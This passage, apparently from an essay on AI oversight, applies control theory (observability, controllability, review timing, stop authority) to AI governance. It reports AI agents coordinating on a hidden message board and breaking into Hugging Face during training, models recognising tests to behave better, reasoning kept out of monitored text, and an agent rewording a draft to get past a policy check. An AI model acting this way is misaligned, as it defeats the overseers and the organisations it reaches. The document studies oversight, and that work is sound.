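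The steps after detection were also slow. A team noticed unauthorised activity in late May, about 46 days before the intrusion began. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, staff traced an alert to a particular evaluation and decided to let the evaluation continue. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. After the alert of 19 July prompted an investigation, OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face within about a day. It took six days to stop all training and use of the main model, and the company shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

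In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) put the gap between the first observable signs and an adequate understanding of them at about two months. They do not treat one case as evidence of a typical delay, but they argue that laboratories should record this interval. They also report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In these cases the evidence was already in the transcripts, but the incidents went undetected until somebody looked.

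METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, carried out the outside review. According to Forlini, they identified 1,200 agents that used the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of agents on the rebuilt board doubled steadily from one on 8 July to 1,200 five days later. It would have doubled about every 12 hours, and proportional correction would have had to take effect within about 17 hours. OpenAI did not get the alert that led to the discovery until 11 days after 8 July.

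OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7–13 July, so the account of the missed signs in May and June comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how people judge them. The company admits that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

Since the incident, OpenAI has connected its monitoring of models' written reasoning to alerts that page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, a severe alert that nobody could explain would lead to a pause, whereas on 27 June the evaluation kept running. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic, like trading halts on a stock exchange.

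OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would be early enough for a 30-minute rule, but the company improved its monitor using lessons from this incident, so the next one may be harder to catch. A page also doesn't help if the person who receives it lets the run continue.

Governments had a slower loop. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law, which would have left regulators dependent on voluntary disclosure. Axios reported on 26 August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena earlier that week, about five weeks after the company's public statement. A regulator can use such an inquiry to punish a company or improve its future conduct, but not to interrupt a three-day intrusion.

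### Publishing time to build beside time to check

The same problem occurs over a longer timescale when developers finish models faster than anyone can review them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish two figures for every new generation of model, "time to build" and "time to check". Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review, the scope of which the team sets in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it to do, and what remains unexplained.

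They chose "time to check" instead of "time to understand" because a review with a fixed scope ends, whereas understanding may not. They treat the comparison between checking time and building time as a warning sign of what they call review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the important uncertainties and incidents from the last one. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building.

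Suppose a developer finishes a model every 60 days, and a single team needs 90 days to review each one. Counting from the start of the first model's training, the team finishes its first review on day 150 and its fourth on day 420. The seventh model is ready that day, so the team is advising on a model three generations old.

A second team would clear the queue, since two teams can finish a review every 45 days on average. But each review would still take 90 days, so its results would arrive 30 days after the next model was ready. To shorten this delay, the developer has to divide reviews into parts that teams can do at the same time, give reviewers access during training, or automate more of the checking and accept the errors that automated reviewers share.

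Publishing the two figures would not stop a laboratory from going ahead, so Rosenbacke and colleagues also want each laboratory to state in advance what reviewers must complete before the next major step. The list could include particular tests, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty. In the two-team example, a rule against releasing a model until reviewers have finished with its predecessor would hold each new model for 30 days.

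Companies could easily manipulate both figures. A developer might start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it leaves out the difficult questions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks, retain the raw logs and publish any override of the completion rule. Until there is one, a laboratory could keep the clocks itself and disclose that it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that the ratio of the two times does not measure safety, because a short review may be excellent and a long one inadequate.

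A laboratory could start publishing these figures next week without giving competitors technical secrets or agreeing to slow down. The researchers think a binding completion rule would need a contract, and eventually a law, because a company that bound itself alone could be at a disadvantage to its rivals. They argue from theories of governance and analogies with practices such as bank supervision, and they acknowledge that the theories do not show that the measures would work. The figures would at least let outsiders see whether review was falling behind, which they now have to infer from release dates and occasional disclosures.

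### A wait before the next model

An overseer that can't shorten its own delay may still keep up if the governed system changes more slowly. Slowing AI development reduces *a* in the condition *ad* < 1, just as faster review reduces *d*.

Proposals for pacing have become more specific during 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, government powers over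 pace, and a speed limit on AI systems that help to build their successors. Under this limit, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself.

The length of the wait determines what reviewers can learn. The fleet's reviewers needed 37 or 38 days of random checks to rule out a harm rate of one in 10,000, which would fit within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one. OpenAI took about 54 days from the first signs that staff noticed in May to the alert of 19 July, and a delay that long would leave only about six days of a 60-day wait for a response. A wait that began only once a model was finished would not have prevented the July incident, because the agents acted during training and testing.

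In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing AI development, as saying that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one. If so, overseers will have to shorten their delays even if the proposal succeeds.

In September, David Sacks, a prominent critic who has advised President Trump on AI, asked why AI companies would need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A company can slow itself without permission. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July incident, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. But no company can slow its competitors, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory that paused alone could lose its position without making the world safer. Sacks's question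 is a good reply to a company that uses the lack of a law as an excuse for doing nothing, though it does not answer the case for a rule that applies to all companies.

Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated, and told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right, a wait of two or three months would delay useful products for little benefit. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reports his view that safety is the developers' responsibility. The July incident is some evidence against leaving safety to developers alone, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) describes his suspicions about the companies' motives. The motives of a proposal's supporters are a reason to examine its details, but they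 do not show whether it would work.

Sacks's most specific objection is to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, above which safety rules would apply. On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, he argued that it would catch smaller developers, who can't absorb compliance costs as easily as rich laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a serious objection to a low threshold, because assessments and audits have fixed costs. Legislators could meet it by raising the threshold or tying the rules to a model's capabilities, without shortening the wait for the most capable models.

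Others doubt that any slowdown will happen. After Anthropic's June statement, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one, and that Elon Musk in particular would never slow down. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Amodei in September, but agreeing with a proposal is much easier than following it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

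A fixed wait would also end on schedule even if reviewers had just found something they couldn't explain. A completion rule avoids this by delaying the next step until the review is finished, but it lets a slow or hostile reviewer block a company indefinitely. A law could combine the two by setting a minimum wait, extending it while specified checks remain unfinished, and letting it run past a final date only if a named official publishes a decision to extend it.

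## Test whether the overseer can see what matters

Giving reviewers more time helps only if what they measure depends on what they need to know. If a model behaves well in every test but badly in use, longer testing will not reveal the problem. Control theorists call a system observable if someone who knows how it works can calculate its internal state from measurements taken over time. Kalman gave an exact test for observability in linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes and add together.

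### Kalman's rank test

Write the *n* quantities that make up the state as a column *x*. Each week they change according to x(t + 1) = A x(t), and the overseer's sensors report y(t) = C x(t). The matrix *A* records how each quantity next week depends on each quantity this week, and *C* records what the sensors pick up. The readings are then Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on, which are equations for the unknown starting state x(0). Stack their coefficients into one matrix with the rows

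C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹.

The system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank *n*, meaning that it has *n* rows, none of which is a combination of the others. Readings after the first *n* add no new equations, because Aⁿ is a combination of the lower powers of *A*.

Suppose a fleet of agents has a state made up of two quantities. Let *p* be the number of unauthorised actions per 10,000 when evaluators test the agents, and *q* the same rate in real use. The developer trains away the faults that tests reveal, so *p* falls by 20% a week, while *q* grows by 10% a week. The evaluator measures only *p*:

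p(t + 1) = 0.8 p(t), q(t + 1) = 1.1 q(t), y(t) = p(t).

Here *C* is (1, 0) and *CA* is (0.8, 0). One row is a multiple of the other, so the matrix they form has rank 1, but observability requires rank 2.

Two fleets that both start with *p* = 10, one with *q* = 1 and the other with *q* = 100, produce identical test results of 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. After ten weeks the tests show about 1 unauthorised action per 10,000 for both fleets, but the second fleet's rate in use has reached about 259 per 10,000. Testing every day instead of every week wouldn't help, because the column for *q* would still contain only zeros.

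A link between the two quantities can fix this. If the developer keeps turning failures from real use into new tests, the test rate might follow p(t + 1) = 0.8 p(t) + 0.1 q(t). The rows become (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.1), the rank is 2, and two readings are enough:

q(0) = (y(1) − 0.8 y(0)) / 0.1.

Readings of 10 and 8.1 give q = 1, while readings of 10 and 18 give q = 100. The overseer can work out q this way only if behaviour in use affects test results. If the effect runs only the other way, so that fixing faults found in tests also improves behaviour in use, the rows are still (1, 0) and (0.8, 0), and these tests can't show whether a developer is right that its fixes carry over to real use.

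The rank test gives only a yes or a no, so a weak link can pass it and still be of little practical use. Estimating *q* requires dividing by 0.1, so an error of 1 in the second reading becomes an error of 10 in the estimate. Adding a second sensor that samples logs from real use avoids this problem because it adds the row (0, 1) directly. A second set of tests of the same kind would only add another multiple of (1, 0).

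Some hidden quantities do no lasting harm because they shrink on their own. If *q* shrank by 10% a week, it would fall from 100 to under 10 in 22 weeks, whether or not anybody saw it. Control theorists call a system detectable if everything its sensors miss dies away on its own. An overseer with too few sensors should use them to watch for problems that persist or grow.

### Questions for an oversight body

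An oversight body can begin by asking which states matter, meaning which conditions of the governed system would call for different responses. It then asks which measurements would come out differently in those conditions. Two more questions concern the data: who produces it, and could the party under measurement change the reading? For the fleet, the answers might look like this:

| Measurement | Does it depend on behaviour in use? | Who produces it | How the measured party could change it |
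|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Only if tests resemble use | Evaluator | Agents recognise the test, or the developer trains on it |
| Agents' summaries of their work | Yes | Agents | Agents leave actions out |
| Database log | Yes | Company | Staff edit the log or withhold part of it |
| Agents' written reasoning | Partly | Agents | Agents reason without writing it down |
| Customer complaints | Yes, for harms that customers notice | Customers | Company makes complaining difficult |

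Different overseers measure different parties. A laboratory's safety team measures the agents and can usually trust its own company's database. A regulator also measures the company, which produces most of the regulator's data.

Evaluators underestimate misbehaviour when a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of real tasks, recognises a fraction *s* of tests, and behaves perfectly in those. The evaluator measures *f*(1 − *s*). A model that misbehaves in 5% of tasks and recognises 90% of tests scores 0.5%, the same as a model that misbehaves in 0.5% of tasks and recognises no tests. Running a hundred times as many tests would measure the 0.5% more precisely but wouldn't help distinguish the two models. The evaluator needs a different kind of measurement, such as hiding some tests among copies of real jobs and comparing the results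 with those of the obvious tests.

Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". In March, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models would sabotage work. METR's main disagreement was that Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developer intended) might not be sensitive enough, and it cited evaluation awareness as grounds for this concern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

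### Before, during and after a run

What an overseer can see also depends on when it looks. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an office agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed something it should not have.

Before deployment, an inspector can read the agent's code and settings. This might reveal that the email tool keeps no proper log, but it can't show what the agent will do. During the run, software placed between the agent and its tools can check, block and record only the actions that pass through it. Afterwards, investigators can combine the surviving evidence from several systems, but they can't recover details that nobody recorded.

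When checked against a log, a rule such as "this tool requires the user's approval" can be found obeyed, broken or undecidable. The third verdict reflects Janssen's argument about missing details in logs. If the log has no field for approvals, the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains. Nian and colleagues propose measuring the share of rules that a record can decide. A company could do this in an afternoon by checking whether its logs have the fields each rule needs.

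Logs of individual actions can also hide the order of events. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first draft, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second version. A log with only the database query and the final email would not show whether the agent had worked around the check.

The record must be trustworthy. Nian and colleagues give their lowest grade to records that anyone can alter unnoticed. Next come logs that only accept additions, then logs in which each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of earlier ones. The highest grade goes to entries with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. A signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was signed, but the entry may have been false from the start, so it matters that it comes from the software checking the agent and not from the agent.

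The evidence that companies could do this is encouraging but narrow. One checking tool, Aegis, blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and kept signed records, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each action. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions, a rate that would stop about 2,400 harmless actions a day in the fleet, three times what its ten reviewers can read. Recovering missing information later works less well. A method that hides statistical signals in agents' text correctly identified the agent behind 82% to 87% of the text in the main tests, but its accuracy at identifying agents was below 25% in a test that stripped out every identifier.

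Even complete records help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company's first search of its transcripts, made after OpenAI's July incident, missed one of four break-ins by its Claude models. The AI-assisted search had left out a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the missed break-in, which dated from January.

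Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about obvious cases, particularly since many of the records had no known connection to the incidents. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, so an outside evaluator would want to check a sample by other means.

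### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The METR reviewers used only the internal version of Anthropic's report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

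Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring, one of the main sensors, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

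An overseer learns little from a "low risk" result if the method would miss a high risk. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and the method gives a "low" result in 95% of cases where the risk really is low. If it also gives a "low" result in 70% of high-risk cases, that result reduces the suspicion only to about 7.6%. If it gives one in only 10% of high-risk cases, the suspicion falls to about 1.2%. These figures are invented, but an evaluator can ask the developer for real ones, measured by building deliberately misaligned models and counting how many the method catches.

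Anthropic acknowledges that its assessment could miss something. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and some might misbehave only in circumstances that are hard to find. These possibilities matter because Jurkovic and colleagues drew reassurance mainly from the models' limited capabilities. A conclusion drawn on that basis must be reassessed for every stronger model, and it fails if a model can deliberately perform below its ability.

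### Visible reasoning as a sensor

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. Overseers can use this text as a second sensor, because a model may write down a harmful plan before carrying it out. The alerts that OpenAI introduced after its July incident rely partly on such text.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Both changes make visible reasoning weaker evidence, although the institute says overseers have no full substitute for it yet.

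A sensor may keep producing plausible readings as it weakens. Suppose a monitor's score equals *c* times the rate of harmful planning, plus or minus an error of 1. When *c* is 0.5, the overseer can estimate the rate to within 2, but when *c* falls to 0.05, it can estimate the rate only to within 20. The observability rank is the same in both cases, so a rank test would not detect the change. An overseer therefore has to keep checking how much of a model's harmful behaviour shows up in its written reasoning, for example in tests where the evaluators already know what the model did.

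Developers can also damage this sensor by rewarding models during training for reasoning that looks acceptable, because a model may learn to write such reasoning without changing what it does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi complains that Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of grading pressure "quite a lot". An evaluator who sees only the finished model may be unable to tell whether this happened, which is one reason to let evaluators examine training as well.

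### Evaluators with employee-level access

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training processes as well as finished models. The proposal is based on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

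METR had already worked with varying degrees of access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts and other company material. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

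An early example shows the value and limits of deeper access. Between August and October, METR spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. With this access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

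Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. A system can therefore be fairly observable to an embedded evaluator but barely observable to the public, which must rely on the evaluator's judgement. A regulator with a legal right to the unredacted version could check that judgement without publishing trade secrets.

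Using an index of benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Both explanations fit the scores, so METR would need some other measurement to tell which is right.

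Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

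These objections are serious. Six people cannot read much of a collection of 481 million transcripts. The worry about independence is harder to judge. METR has since published criticisms that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, which is some evidence that the ties do not silence it. The ties could still affect which questions METR asks, and outsiders would have trouble noticing the ones it didn't ask. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator with different ties check the first one's work.

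### What remains without a linear model

Kalman's test requires the matrices *A* and *C*, and nobody has them for AI in society. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that anyone ever will. It treats AI as a complex system, one whose many parts interact so that the behaviour of the whole is hard to work out even when the parts are known. New abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. In 2020, GPT-3 could learn a task from a few demonstrations, although earlier models with a similar structure could not. Failures can also cascade, as when a power cut disables the internet and the loss of the internet causes more power cuts.

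Predictions can also change what they predict. Kolt and colleagues describe algorithms that forecast house prices, influence what people pay, and then use those prices in new forecasts. Evaluations can similarly change the equations that describe the system being measured if developers train models to do well on them.

This is a strong objection to any claim that an overseer has passed the rank test. In the two-quantity example, the estimate of *q* depended on the link being 0.1. If the link weakened to 0.05 without anyone noticing, the fleet with *q* = 100 would give readings of 10 and 13, and the formula would put *q* at 50. The calculated matrix would still have full rank. Overseers should therefore prefer measuring an important quantity directly, even imperfectly, to inferring it through an assumed relationship.

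Failing the test is a more robust result. If two situations call for different responses but would produce the same readings, no analysis of those readings can tell the situations apart, whether the system is linear or not. An oversight body can check for this without equations by writing down a safe situation and a dangerous one, then listing what its sensors would show in each. If the lists match, it needs another sensor or a precaution that works in both cases.

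An overseer that can see what matters now may not be able to once the AI system changes. A test with a maximum score of 100 can separate a model that scores 60 from one that scores 80, but not two much stronger models that both score 100. Kolt and colleagues note that improving AI has already made several benchmarks obsolete in this way. The check therefore needs repeating for every new generation of models, and it can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Broad sources such as incident reports and complaints help a little, because people can report a kind of harm that no test was designed to measure.

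Kolt and colleagues argue that by the time people properly understand an AI system's effects, it may be too late to intervene. They compare this with a pandemic, in which border closures do the most good early, when officials know the least. They want regulators to be able to act early and at scale, then adjust as information arrives. They also observe that current frameworks allow for revision without specifying what information would prompt it. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. An overseer could still name some readings that would make it act, while remaining free to respond to others.

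Early action creates its own observability problem. If an overseer restricts a model early and no disaster follows in the next few months, the restriction may have prevented one or may never have been needed. The overseer should therefore plan how to find out which is true, for example by continuing to test the restricted model in a sealed environment.

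## Test whether the overseer can change what happens

A regulator may know exactly what is wrong with an AI model but be unable to do anything about it because people are running copies on their own computers. Control theorists call a system controllable if the available actions can move it from any state to any other. Kalman's test for this has the same form as his test for observability, with the overseer's actions in place of its sensors.

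### Two copies of the same model

As before, *x* is the column of quantities that make up the state, and *A* records how they change from week to week if nobody acts. Let u(t) be what the overseer does in week *t*, and let *B* record the effect of each action on each quantity. Then

x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t), which gives x(2) = A²x(0) + AB u(0) + B u(1).

The overseer can't alter the term A²x(0). It can only add multiples of the columns of *B* and *AB*. With *n* quantities and *n* weeks, it can use the columns of

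B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B,

and the system is controllable exactly when the matrix they form has rank *n*.

Suppose a developer hosts one copy of a model on its own servers and has released another for anyone to download. People misuse the hosted copy *h* times a week and the downloaded copies *d* times. Left alone, *h* grows by 10% a week and *d* by 5%. The overseer can make the developer close accounts, which prevents *u* misuses of the hosted copy:

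h(t + 1) = 1.1 h(t) − u(t), d(t + 1) = 1.05 d(t).

Here *B* is the column (−1, 0) and *AB* is (−1.1, 0). *AB* is a multiple of *B*, so the rank is 1, but controllability requires 2. The overseer can hold *h* at any level but has no influence on *d*. If *d* starts at 100, it will reach about 1,260 after a year. Threatening the developer with bigger fines wouldn't help, because the developer can't reach the downloaded copies either.

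An overseer can tolerate a quantity it can't influence if that quantity dies away on its own. Control theorists call a system stabilisable if this is true of everything the available actions can't influence. If people gradually moved to newer models and *d* shrank by 5% a week, it would fall from 100 to about 7 in a year. Even then, people would misuse the downloaded copies about 2,000 times in all, so the overseer would still have to decide whether it can accept that total. Falling download numbers would be weak evidence that the harm was fading, because a criminal who has a copy can keep using it.

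A system can also pass the rank test when the overseer has no useful action. Suppose some people use the hosted copy's answers to improve the downloaded one, so that d(t + 1) = 1.05 d(t) + 0.2 h(t). Then *AB* becomes (−1.1, −0.2) and the rank is 2. But the overseer can't push *h* below zero, and even with no misuse of the hosted copy (*h* = 0), *d* grows by 5% a week. The test assumes actions can have any size and either direction, which is rarely true of a regulator's powers.

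To reduce *d*, the overseer needs an action that affects it directly. The overseer might persuade cloud companies to refuse to run the model, although this would not affect copies on private machines. The best time to act is before release, while the developer still holds every copy.

Manheim and Homewood draw on control theory to say that controllability depends on a known system and enough feedback. Strictly, Kalman's test involves no feedback, since it determines only whether suitable actions exist. The overseer needs feedback to choose the right action, and it needs to know the system to fill in the matrices *A* and *B*, which can both change when the governed system does.

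AI agents make this harder because they can change more of themselves than ordinary machines can. Eslami and Yu distinguish five levels of agency. At the lowest, the agent follows a fixed policy. At higher levels it also updates its memory and parameters, chooses among tools and strategies, rearranges its own workflow, and finally revises its goals. Each level adds quantities that the overseer may need to influence. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had been misusing and wiped their message board. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting, because OpenAI had removed the old one without changing whatever led the agents to build it.

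### Seven means of action

The table rates the main actions a public regulator can take. The times are rough estimates. Some examples come from banking and carmaking, where overseers have had such powers for much longer.

| Action | Reach | Strength | Speed | Reversible? | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | What the developer knows | Weak alone | Days to weeks | Yes | 108 on-site reviews of one Swiss bank |
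| Set conditions | Developer's future conduct | Moderate | Weeks to months | Yes | Extra capital requirements for the same bank |
| Restrict access | Users of hosted copies | Moderate | Hours to days | Yes | Order barring US agencies from one company's AI |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hosted copies | Strong if the earlier version is safe | Hours to days | Yes | Car recalls, a partial parallel |
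| Halt | Systems on the developer's machines | Strong | Minutes to days | Mostly | US shutdown of two AI models |
| Fine | Developer's finances | Depends on its wealth | Months to years | Yes | The Swiss bank's supervisor lacked this power |
| Withdraw from the market | Legal sales in one country | Strong | Weeks to months | Slowly | Expulsion of failing banks from a clearing house |

None of these actions affects a copy on a stranger's computer. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that a carmaker can trace and recall the cars it sold, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) after they are published. Publishing the weights also leaves no company in which to place a supervisor.

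In the two American examples, the government used strong powers on AI companies. A press release from Rep. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models because of their hacking abilities, and calls this use of the law awkward. The Hill reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after talks with the Pentagon over safety guardrails broke down. That order affected government users but did not change the models.

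A fine works only if it costs the company more than the company gains by carrying on. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the proposals discussed below, set penalties for breaking an emergency order at up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). One violation lasting a year could cost $3.65 billion. That would ruin most start-ups, but it is about 0.7% of $517 billion, The Information's upper figure for the value of computing deals Anthropic made in eleven months, as reported by Rosenbacke and colleagues. The bill also made wilful violations a crime, which may worry executives more than the fines.

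Reversibility matters most when the overseer is unsure. If the overseer restricts a harmless model for a week, users lose a week of use. Rolling back an agent that has been deleting records prevents further deletions but doesn't restore the records, so the overseer should ask whether the harm can be undone, as well as whether the remedy can.

### A supervisor with stop authority

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI laboratories need supervisors and not just evaluators. An evaluator may inspect, warn and publish. A supervisor could also stop a laboratory from taking any action on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox. The supervisor's team would work inside the laboratory with the same access as employees. METR has begun to receive that access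 at Anthropic, but without the authority to stop such actions.

The paper also proposes that the team be independent in ways that outsiders can check. Participating laboratories would pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body, so that no laboratory could threaten its supervisor's income. The person with the authority to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the laboratory could not dismiss them. The paper's model is NASA, where a separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks the software that astronauts' lives depend on. It cites Enron as a warning, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions before both firms collapsed.

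A pooled fund reduces any one laboratory's influence but not the industry's. If five companies supply all the money and all dislike a decision, they could threaten to leave together. A levy set by law would be safer.

A supervisor should have options between a polite letter and a shutdown. Under the proposal, a concern goes to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to its board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. A company can ignore warnings at the lower steps if it knows that the highest step will never lead to an order. The board should not be the last step, either in name or in practice. Manheim and Homewood cite research by Cullen and Brennan, which found that boards cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once.

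The time limits have to suit the harm. At two days each, the three steps would take six days, twice as long as the intrusion into Hugging Face. In such cases the supervisor needs to be able to stop first and argue afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. They also want a record of the supervisor's decisions *not* to act, because supervisors can fail by never using a power they hold.

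A stop that nobody has used or tested is unproven. A drill might reveal that the night manager's password has expired, or that the agents restart automatically ten minutes after someone halts them. One successful drill is weak evidence, though. Even if a stop works in ten out of ten independent drills, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time, a company needs 59 successes in a row, which would take more than a year of weekly drills. The drills also have to resemble emergencies, with agents busy on real work and no warning to the staff.

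The number of stops is a poor measure of a supervisor, because many stops may mean either that the supervisor is vigilant or that earlier checks are failing. Rosenbacke and colleagues think it is more informative to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them, before a stop was needed. An oversight body could publish both numbers, along with the date of its last drill.

In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything. A contract might quickly give an outsider that power, but the company could withdraw just when a stop threatened years of work. The researchers suggest that stops on training and release take effect only once a set number of laboratories have signed. Their list of fifty older mechanisms, from referees to quarantine, illustrates the idea but does not test it on AI. Three of the researchers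 disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Credit Suisse and its supervisor

In March 2023, Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two large global banks, came close to insolvency after clients withdrew large sums, and its rival UBS took it over. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the case to argue that a supervisor must use the powers it has. By their account, the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) worried about the bank for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest ones.

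FINMA (2023) says nearly the opposite, that it "exhausted its options and legal powers". Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and recorded 382 points requiring action, 113 of them high or critical risk. From 2012 onwards it reprimanded the bank nine times, filed sixteen criminal charges and concluded fourteen enforcement proceedings, three of them against individuals. It also demanded extra capital, intervened in pay and restricted some of the bank's business. FINMA says these actions had an effect but did not overcome the causes of the loss of confidence.

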